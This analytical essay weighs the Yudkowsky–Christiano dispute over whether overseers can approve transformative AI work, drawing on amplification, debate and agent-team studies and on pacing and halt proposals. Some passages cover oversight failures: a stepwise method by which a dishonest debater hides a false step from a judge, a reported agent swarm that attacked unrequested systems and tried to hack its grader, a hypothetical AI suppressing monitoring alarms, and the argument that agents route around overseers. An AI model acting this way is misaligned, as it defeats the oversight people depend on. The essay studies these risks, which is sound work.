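Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether workers who each handle a small piece of a problem can jointly solve one that none of them could solve alone. Yudkowsky expected them to fail at inventing Hessian-free optimisation, for example. Researchers have tested the question on easier problems, using algorithms, people and, more recently, teams of AI agents.

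### Toy algorithms

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. Another was working out where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times. To find the item's position after 12 shuffles, the method splits the problem into two questions, where the item is after six shuffles and where an item starting from there would be after six more. Each of those splits into two questions about three shuffles, and so on down to a single shuffle, which the method can look up. A copy of the AI can answer one question without knowing anything about the others.

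The AI learned all five tasks and was at most modestly slower to learn than an AI trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Training also stayed stable, even though the AI was learning from a group made up largely of copies of itself.

This supports Christiano's hope that the loop can work as a training method. It does not address Yudkowsky's doubt, because the researchers wrote the splitting rules themselves. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems.

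### People with minutes and no overview

Ought (2018), a nonprofit research group, studied that question with human volunteers and contractors under the name factored cognition. It built two web applications, Mosaic and Relay. In Mosaic, people broke a question into subquestions and answered those separately, while in Relay they could divide the work however they liked.

In the Relay trials, people took short turns at mathematical problems that required some programming. A participant quoted in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* remembered a problem that needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. One person could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. But the groups did not find the problems easy, and the organisers could not tell whether the fault lay with the problems, the teams or the software.

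The group then switched from solving problems to judging experts' work. By late 2019, more than 60 participants worked a combined total of over 150 hours a week. The judges could read only 650 characters. In one trial, each participant saw a single step of a short argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some false claims because a step looked implausible. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, which made the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

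These results somewhat favor Yudkowsky's view, since Christiano's scheme needs trees with thousands of tasks and people struggled with five. But they are weak evidence about what is possible, because the participants had little practice and AI helpers could fill a far larger tree than anyone would pay people to fill.

### Summaries of books the judges had not read

OpenAI ran a more ambitious test with AI workers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 models that could take in only about 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, far less than a novel. The researchers cut each book into sections, had the AI summarise each one, then had it summarise batches of those summaries until one was left.

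People trained the AI by comparing summaries of one piece of a book at a time, looking only at the text the AI had been given. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the AI's summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the shorter summaries they were built from, because mistakes at each level carried through to the top. More training on the upper levels did not help.

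Some mistakes came directly from the lack of an overview. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning a dance. The AI saw only that passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up through small details. If each sign of growing resentment is too minor for a chapter summary, the resentment will be missing from the book summary too.

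Christiano, who helped manage the project, could count it as a modest success because the workers produced something that no single call to the model could have produced, and people supervised them without reading the books. But the errors are of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, where the meaning depends on the whole and no worker sees the whole. Current models can read a novel without splitting the task, but the same errors could return on anything too large for one model to take in.

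### Checking one branch with a debate

Checking a large tree takes a lot of work even if the workers do their jobs well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method that requires less checking. Two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. If one AI makes a false claim, its opponent can point to the part that is wrong, and the debate then focuses on that part.

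In the earlier tree of 11,111 tasks, one debate would visit only the original question and one task on each of the four levels below it, and the human would have to settle only the last of these five. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI says that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function and cites the manual of a library it uses. The second replies that the company runs a different version of that library. The human can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

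Following one branch may be the only practical option. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI can reason in steps that are compact for it but far too long to spell out for a person. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could in principle get correct answers to problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. Their proof assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore always find the flaw in a false argument.

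### Faults that nobody can find

In 2020, *Debate update* described debates between people about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would need the debaters' help. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

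The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. A fast test shows that it has smaller prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. To deny that these factors exist, a dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one of these two claims is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to know something about where the factors are.

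A debater can do much the same with a false answer to an ordinary question:

1. Pick a related subclaim that has about an even chance of being true.
2. Claim that the subclaim is true.
3. Claim that the subclaim, if true, implies the answer.
4. Defend each of those two claims in the same way.

Because the answer is false, one of the two claims must be false, but the debater may not know which. Ten rounds of splitting give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, and in the simplest case exactly one is false. A judge who checks one step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. The judge must check 973 steps to have a 95% chance, so the debaters might as well write out the whole argument for someone to check.

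The judge can't distrust arguments just because they are long, since honest ones can be as long and as dependent on every step. Any step the judge checks will be correct in an honest argument and almost always correct in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes, and that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

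The problem affects amplification too. Barnes explained in the comments that a tree can include subquestions the AI doesn't know how to answer, and people may be unable to tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. This is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side, and it came from Christiano's own research. However, it bears more on whether an overseer can check the group's answer than on whether the group can find one.

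### Betting on where the fault is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that a debater no longer has to find the faulty step. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. The prover wins more the further off the estimate was, and the stakes rise each round.

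Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true but still judges the overall claim false. If the prover bets on one subclaim, it is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the fault the same way in the next round, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding it.

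The main theorem has two halves. Whatever a dishonest prover does, there is an estimator that keeps its average winnings low, using an amount of computation that is not too much greater than the prover's. An honest prover can also win against any estimator, but this half needs two assumptions:

- The AI can correctly answer every subquestion in its own argument.
- The argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion.

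The number ρ measures an argument's stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Then ρ is 4, so if each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance. In an argument with ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10. The reward that the theorem guarantees an honest prover shrinks by a factor of ρ with every level of the tree, so a deep argument with a high ρ gives developers very little signal to train on.

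The bound on the estimator's work also grows very fast with the number of subclaims in each split. For q subclaims it contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 when q is 2 and about a billion when q is 10, so provers have to split claims into only a few parts at a time. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability.

This gives Christiano a partial answer to the problem he and Barnes had found. The method protects against false arguments whether or not they are stable, but it rejects a correct plan if the only arguments for it are unstable. Yudkowsky could reply that this is likely to be true of plans for transformative work, which have many steps that all have to go right, and the theorem can't be used to settle whether it is.

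### Long tasks and teams of AI agents

AI agents have made it much easier to test division of labour on real work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that cut a task into the smallest possible steps, had several AI calls vote on each one, and got all of the million or so steps right. This helps Christiano's case, because rare mistakes are a serious threat to large trees. But the analysis assumes that the voters' mistakes are independent, and the paper leaves to future work the case where the AI must supply insights as well as carry out steps, although Yudkowsky's doubt was about insights.

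In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the code was below expert quality, and one unfinished part could hold up all 16 agents. The project shows that a team of agents can build something very large, but researchers have to compare teams with single agents to find out whether dividing the work helped.

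ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks, is useful for experiments on splitting hard problems into small steps. In each task, an agent gets a working program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then compare the behavior of the two programs.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, gave the whole task to a lead agent, which handed out parts to workers that saw only those parts, much as in Christiano's tree. They used three OpenAI models: Sol (the strongest), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest). A team led by any of the three did better than a single agent using the same model as the lead. All-Sol teams cost three to seven times as much as Sol alone.

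The limited Luna workers were most useful before anyone wrote code, when they ran the original program to find out what it did. A Sol lead with sixteen Luna workers doing this came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. When Luna workers wrote the code instead, the team did worse than Sol on its own. Luna workers under Terra, a weaker lead than Sol, also scored about 10% below Sol on its own.

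The results fit Christiano's hope better than the amount of computation suggests. Christiano and colleagues argued that amplification does not need efficient teamwork, because a group only has to do slightly better than one copy to be worth learning from. Distillation is then supposed to remove the need for the extra computation. However, developers might get equally good answers by letting one agent work for longer, in which case splitting the task adds nothing.

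### Teams and single agents at equal cost

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) let a main agent hand work to subagents on randomly chosen programming tasks. The teams scored only about 1 to 5 points higher than a single agent and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

The gains were larger on hard ProgramBench tasks, whereas Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues then tried adding one sentence to a single agent's instructions, telling it to explore the original program thoroughly before writing anything. These are the average results on 16 hard tasks:

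| Model | Single agent's score | Gain with subagents | Extra cost of subagents | Gain from the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 275% | 6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 291% | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | 176% | −1.5 points |

With the oldest model, one sentence recovered most of the team's gain, so extra checking probably accounted for much of the benefit. The newest model checked its own work for longer, and subagents added less.

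Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found a similar pattern on questions that require several facts in sequence. A single agent matched or beat a team when both had the same thinking budget. They argue from information theory that a single agent uses its budget more efficiently as long as it makes good use of the information in its context. Teams become competitive when the single agent fails to do this, or when the teams get more computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that teams with an advantage on one-shot problems often lose it when agents have to act and respond over many steps.

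In at least one case, a team of agents beat a single agent at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues gave agents many hours on three hard tasks and did not let them stop early. On delta, a program that displays differences between files, the team finished clearly ahead with both models tested. With the older model, the single agent put all 7,728 lines of its code in one file, while the team divided its code among 22 files. The team and the single agent were about level on the second task, and the team did worse on the third. With so few runs, this is closer to a case study than a general result.

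Lyu and colleagues also ran an experiment much like Ought's relay. They cleared a single agent's memory of its work every three hours and had it continue from the code it had left behind. In all six comparisons, agents whose memory was cleared made faster progress in the first hour than agents that kept theirs. The agents with cleared memory finished clearly ahead in one comparison and about level in the other five. In the comparison where they finished clearly ahead, the agent that kept its memory had spent an hour on the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed no more tests.

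This supports Christiano's claim that many scientists taking week-long turns could match one scientist working for a year. It is much weaker evidence about ten-minute turns, because each new session had three hours and could read all the code. The benefit may not be general either, since *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that limiting the context an agent kept worsened its performance.

### Failures between the parts

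Some failures show where an understanding of the whole program was missing, though test scores do not measure that understanding. In an additional trial, Lyu and colleagues had a team of agents rebuild the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine libraries to a different subagent. A single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of those tests required the libraries to access part of the core. The team did not build that connection because no agent was responsible for it.

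Teams also broke working code more often and more severely than single agents. On the task where the team did worse, the main agent added an error check that rejected a string followed by a line break, which is how every import line in that language ends. It then ran 27 of its own tests, all on one-line programs, and none found the fault. Lyu and colleagues traced 15 breaks in the teams' long runs to changes in code that many features shared. In 14 of these cases, the agent had tested its change, but not on any input that the change had broken.

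These failures support Yudkowsky's doubt on a small scale, because each part could look fine to the agent working on it while the whole failed. But single agents made the same kind of mistake. The researchers could also find the faults with hidden tests that compared the agents' work with a program that already worked, whereas an overseer judging a plan for transformative work would have no finished version to compare it with.

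## Which tasks are needed: pivotal acts, competitiveness or a slowdown

Whether these faults matter depends on what people need the AI to do. A team of agents that sometimes breaks working code may still be good enough to hunt for security holes or run a researcher's experiments. The dilemma's second premise is that such help isn't enough, because an overseer can't judge transformative work. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about which work is needed, and in 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked for a slowdown that could change what is needed.

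### The case for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky gives his fullest account in items 5 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, written in 2022 and now on MIRI's website. Item 5 concerns the safe-but-useless trade-off. He writes that anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge, but a sponge would not stop the next developer (his example was Facebook AI Research) from building a dangerous AI.

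In item 6, Yudkowsky therefore sets a different test. Somebody has to align an AI while it performs a "pivotal act", a single very large task that prevents other people from building an unaligned AI. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train AI. He does not advocate this. He thinks it would take slightly more power than a pivotal act needs, since tiny machines would have to find every GPU in a complicated open world, and that some easier act would do. He also thinks every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable, so he prefers an example he can honestly disown.

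He uses the example to test alignment proposals by asking whether each method could align a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He says many clever-sounding ideas fail this test, either because the resulting system could not do anything so powerful or because a system that could would be hard to align. An AI that can burn every GPU can also build nanotechnology, and its owners have given it permission to do so.

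Item 7 is the claim that no weak pivotal act exists. Such an act would have to meet three conditions together:

- The AI that performs it is weak enough to be safe for that reason alone.
- The act prevents any other AI from destroying the world a year later.
- People cannot already do it without AI.

Yudkowsky says nobody has named an act like this because none exists, and he sees no reason why one should. The developers it must stop don't want to be stopped, and they are roughly as capable as the people trying to stop them. He writes that setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments would be cool, but a big laboratory or an open-source group would still go ahead.

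Later in the list he adds that developers cannot train an AI for such an act through repeated trial and error. They can let a program play millions of games of Go, but they cannot let an AI fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. The overseer would also have no past attempts from which to learn what a good plan looks like.

The third condition is the weakest part of this argument. People may be unable to do something because nobody knows how, or because it takes more skilled labour than there is. Suppose the world's important software consists of a million programs, and an expert needs a week to check and repair each one. A single expert would need about 19,000 years. A million copies of an AI no better than the expert could finish in a week, and an overseer could understand any one of the repairs. Yudkowsky's argument covers only work that nobody knows how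 to do. He could still reply that rivals would have a million copies too, and that secure software would not stop them from training a dangerous AI.

His standard for success is otherwise low. He would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He rejects weak systems because he thinks they leave the main danger unchanged, even if they work perfectly.

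### How close the rivals are

All three items depend on somebody else being close to building unrestricted AI. In item 4, Yudkowsky predicts that five more developers will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Elsewhere in the list, he puts the gap at six months, a year or three years. Without these rivals, a weak AI that helped doctors and checked code would be a good thing to have, and people could take decades to build anything stronger.

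There is good evidence that the rivals are close. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he puts the US lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months.

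It is less clear that the rivals would refuse to hold back. In 2022, Yudkowsky could point to large developers whose leaders openly disdained talk of AI safety. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits within hours of each other on November 30, 2026. It also notes that Amodei had made a similar call eleven weeks earlier and that no new law had followed. A company that would stop if the others did is easier to deal with than one that would never stop, but both kinds keep building until somebody imposes binding limits on all of them.

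### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered later in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI might well disempower humanity permanently, and that people have to get alignment right the first time it really matters. He disagreed that people could learn little from earlier failures, and he thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided.

In his view, aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in several ways at once, and no single one has to be decisive:

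- They can advance alignment research, so that people know more by the time they build stronger systems.
- They can demonstrate the risk of unaligned AI convincingly enough that companies and governments act.
- They can use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

Free energy here means easy opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as a computer network with an obvious security hole or a very profitable trade. If aligned systems have already closed the holes and made the trades, it will be harder for a dangerous new system to get money and computers quickly.

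Christiano also objected to the order of events in Yudkowsky's stories. He did not expect an AI that could build nanotechnology to appear in a world otherwise like that of 2022. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so they should get systems that do slightly less impressive things first. By the time anyone has an AI that can build nanotechnology, weaker systems will either have caused a catastrophe by less exotic means or have transformed research and development. A defender would then start from a much stronger position than anyone has now.

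This matters most for research. Christiano expected that well before AI became catastrophically dangerous, it would help with alignment by suggesting ideas, spotting their flaws and proposing changes. He argued that when AI can double the pace of AI research in general, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal, though he accepted that this doesn't solve the problem.

Christiano's political objection was that a laboratory able to destroy every GPU against the will of the world's governments could also dictate anything else it liked, so governments would be right to treat it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how hard a secret takeover would be and how strongly states would respond. Ordinary political work to restrict dangerous AI might need unusual luck, but he considered it much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky's estimate of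 humanity's overall odds of survival implied.

Finally, Christiano rejected the claim that people could not check an AI's contributions to alignment. He wrote that this did not match experience of research and development, where, in almost every field, verifying work is much easier than producing it. If he is right, an overseer can approve much work they could never have done, and approval-bounded agents can do much more of what humanity needs.

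Since 2022, AI has become very useful before causing a global catastrophe, as Christiano predicted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But this is a speed-up in capabilities, and Christiano's argument depends on progress in alignment speeding up by a similar amount. If it doesn't, the finding could count against his argument.

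His claim about checking is strongest where the work can be tested, as when engineers load a bridge or programmers run a program. But an idea for aligning an AI stronger than any yet built may pass every available test and fail only when applied to that AI. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found in debates are another reason for caution, because neither side could locate the fault.

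Aligned systems must still do a lot even if no single pivotal act is required. They can use up free energy only if they are good enough to reach it first, which is why Christiano wants safe AI to be competitive. A safe system that costs ten times as much as its rivals, to use his old example, would leave them most of the opportunities. He replaces one enormous task with a long contest in which approved systems must nearly keep up throughout. An overseer can probably judge many of the individual tasks in that contest, but waiting for its judgement must not slow the systems much.

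### Critch's pivotal processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) accepted Yudkowsky's argument that no weak AI could safely perform a pivotal act, but drew a different lesson from it. He agreed that humanity needs a large change of course but did not want one institution to make it alone.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet becomes far more secure, and a network of devices stands ready to emit electromagnetic pulses that would disable any equipment appearing to run rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all on the world. Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies reached the same outcome by designing the devices, installing them in their own territories and securing their own networks.

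Critch thinks the process is safer because the changes come piece by piece. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone's GPUs would frighten its competitors, who would race to carry out a pivotal act of their own. It would also need employees willing to violate property laws and cross borders by force, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. Critch doesn't predict that states and companies will manage the necessary coordination, but he thinks it is a better thing to attempt.

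Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are.

Other readers raised practical problems. One doubted that anybody could build such a pulse emitter without a chemical warhead, so the immune system would in effect fire missiles. A system based in the United States that detected a rogue AI in China would have to fire into China, perhaps on a false alarm. Another reader argued that only computers could do so much monitoring, and that any computers complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would be complex enough for one to hack. The AI could then suppress the alarm until it had moved to machines that the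 pulses could not reach.

These criticisms weaken Critch's example, which he had said needed much more detail, but they do less damage to his distinction. Each government could judge the devices on its own soil and the security of its own networks, so a process might let many overseers approve a large change in parts, even if none of them could have approved the whole. Someone would still have to check that the parts worked together and that no country had hidden a dangerous project.

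### Five candidate tasks

The premise that transformative work lies beyond approval looks much stronger for some tasks than for others.

| Task | Who thinks it would be enough? | Could an overseer judge the output? | What has happened since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Christiano counts it as one of several contributions. Yudkowsky doubts that people could safely rely on it. | Partly. Experiments can refute an idea, but may not reveal how it will work on a much stronger AI. | AI now helps with research at the leading companies, including research that makes AI stronger. |
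| Defending software | Nobody in this dispute thinks it is enough alone. Critch makes it part of his immune system. | Mostly. People can test a repair, though they can't be sure that no other hole remains. | Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Its models did much of the finding, as Parekh reports. |
| Verifying treaties | MIRI considers a verified halt the way out, but it does not rely on an AI to create one. | Mostly for chips and data centres, which inspectors can visit. Secret work on algorithms is harder to detect. | There is no treaty to limit AI. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. |
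| Persuading governments | Christiano thinks convincing demonstrations of risk would help. Yudkowsky thinks better public argument would not stop the rivals. | Partly. An overseer can check facts, but may miss manipulation that also works on the overseer. | Several AI leaders have asked for binding limits. By early December 2026 the US had passed no new law in response. |
| Nanotechnology | Yudkowsky uses it to indicate the power required, not as a recommendation. | Probably not, for an unfamiliar design that copies itself and acts in the open. | Nobody has built machines like the ones he describes. |

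Persuasion has worked in a way that neither side described, because an accident supplied the kind of demonstration that Christiano hoped aligned systems would provide. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that began the companies' recent calls for limits, gives two reasons, one of which is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader that was evaluating them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

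Defending software is a task that an overseer can easily judge and that AI does on a large scale, but its usefulness is limited because the same abilities help attackers. For example, VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

As Yudkowsky would expect, the tasks that overseers can judge best do not stop a determined developer by themselves, and overseers are worst at judging the one task that obviously could. Treaty verification is the most important exception, because inspectors already understand much of the work and it could help to stop developers. But it requires governments to have agreed to a treaty.

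### Removing the rivals

Yudkowsky wrote in item 4 of *AGI Ruin* that if powerful developers all hold back together, they only postpone the time limit. Lifting it would require completely stopping progress in both computer hardware and software across the whole Earth. In 2022 he did not present this as achievable.

MIRI has since made a halt its main policy. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international ban on the development of superintelligence. Later that year, MIRI's technical governance researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track chips to check compliance,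 and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI.

The ban on research matters because a limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. If better algorithms tripled what developers could do with the same chips each year, then after four years a training run at the limit would be equivalent to 81 of the original ones. MIRI's researchers thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

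Then, on July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a milder request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei adopted the phrase in his September essay and said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing to flattening a curve, with governments letting AI advance quickly when they are comfortable with security and slowing it when they are not. Leicht also complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice, which lets opponents attack pacing for things its supporters don't want.

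Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because AI was then too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compares trying to learn about the dangers from those systems to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time for alignment. This is close to Christiano's view that people can learn a lot from weaker systems before the first critical attempt.

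### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a power to hold back models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. The speed limit, the most specific of these, would require a company that trains a much more capable model to wait before using it to make future models stronger. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen.

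The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successor without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to soon. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much these waits would delay AI progress, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14 days, if it kept to them throughout, would postpone these by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively.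 The group estimates that the six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. All these figures are medians and are very uncertain.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds the 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of self-improvement and a critical level of ability, so the waits would total 84 days. Lifland's estimate for the automation of research is even shorter, presumably because a company can keep working with its previous model during each wait.

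Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Governments would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, for which he suggests MIRI's draft as one model. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing. He believes reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

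Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers the worry about China by pointing out that the US has other ways to restrain it and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. A lead of six to twelve months leaves room for a wait of a few months but not for a slowdown of many years, so Lifland's plan needs China's agreement much more than Amodei's does.

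David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that the many businesses that make small custom models cannot absorb the fixed costs, while big laboratories can, especially if they sell a single family of models. The problem is real for any cost that is not lower for smaller developers. A $10 million assessment would take 0.1% of a $10 billion budget, but all of a start-up's $10 million budget.

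Parekh notes that the proposed rules apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of this objection for small firms. But if Yudkowsky is right, the exemption will become less safe as better chips and algorithms allow ever weaker developers to build dangerous AI. The law would have to cover more developers over time, which would strengthen Sacks's complaint. Sacks also does not show that the risk is small, so his objection is mainly a reason to design the rules carefully.

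### How a slowdown changes what safe AI must do

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes people's ability to make AI safe from their ability to restrain its development when safety requires it. The two can partly substitute for each other, in ways that depend on the kind of restraint.

A delay leaves the task as hard as before but gives the overseer longer to get ready for it. On the invented scale used earlier, the overseer starts at level 100, the task needs level 150, and each round of amplification adds 10%. Suppose that a round takes four months and that the first rival AI capable of causing a catastrophe is 12 months away:

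| Delay to the rival | Time available | Rounds completed | Overseer can judge up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 3 | 133 |
| 2 months | 14 months | 3 | 133 |
| 1 year | 24 months | 6 | 177 |

The two-month delay is roughly Lifland's estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days, and one year is the low end of what Amodei hopes to gain. The overseer passes level 150 after 20 months, so a delay of eight months would be just enough. If the gains halve each round instead, the overseer never gets past level 120, and no delay helps unless researchers find a better method.

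A slowdown could also hold back the overseer, because each round of Christiano's loop involves training a new, more capable assistant. A ban on stronger models would stop the loop at its current level. Anthropic's waiting period partly avoids this problem, since the company lets safety and security teams use a new model 14 days before capability researchers can.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to agree on limits to how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen quote them as warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond people's understanding. Their proposal would reduce the gap between the agent and its overseer. On the invented scale, a company whose overseers could judge plans up to level 100 might be allowed an agent of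 level 110 but not 160. The task would still be at 150, but a careful developer would no longer have to worry that a competitor had skipped the intermediate levels.

If a halt held, it would lower the level of the task, because governments and inspectors, rather than an AI, would stop the other developers. AI might still be needed to design drugs, repair software and help inspectors look for hidden data centres, and people could check much of this work. If none of it required more than level 90, an agent too weak to devise anything above level 90 would be both safe and sufficient, and the dilemma would not arise while the halt lasted.

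## Whether agents capable of such tasks can stay within approval

Without a halt, people may need an agent that can devise plans well above the level its overseer can judge. The dilemma's third premise is that approval no longer constrains such an agent. Ability alone does not prove this, since a brilliant employee can still follow instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to explain why training an AI to solve very hard problems would also tend to make it get around the people in charge. They gave their reasons at length in late 2021, in written conversations with Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, alignment researchers who were more optimistic.

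### Red cars and blue cars

In item 8 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because any method that works for red cars also works for blue. He had used the same comparison with Ngo. In the case of powerful AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody has a recipe for a hard new problem, so an agent has to search among possible actions for some that lead to the desired result.
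2. To do this well on many problems, it needs general skills, such as predicting consequences, noticing obstacles and finding ways round them.
3. An overseer who might reject a plan or switch the agent off is also an obstacle to most results.
4. The skills that get an agent round a technical obstacle can therefore get it round the overseer too.

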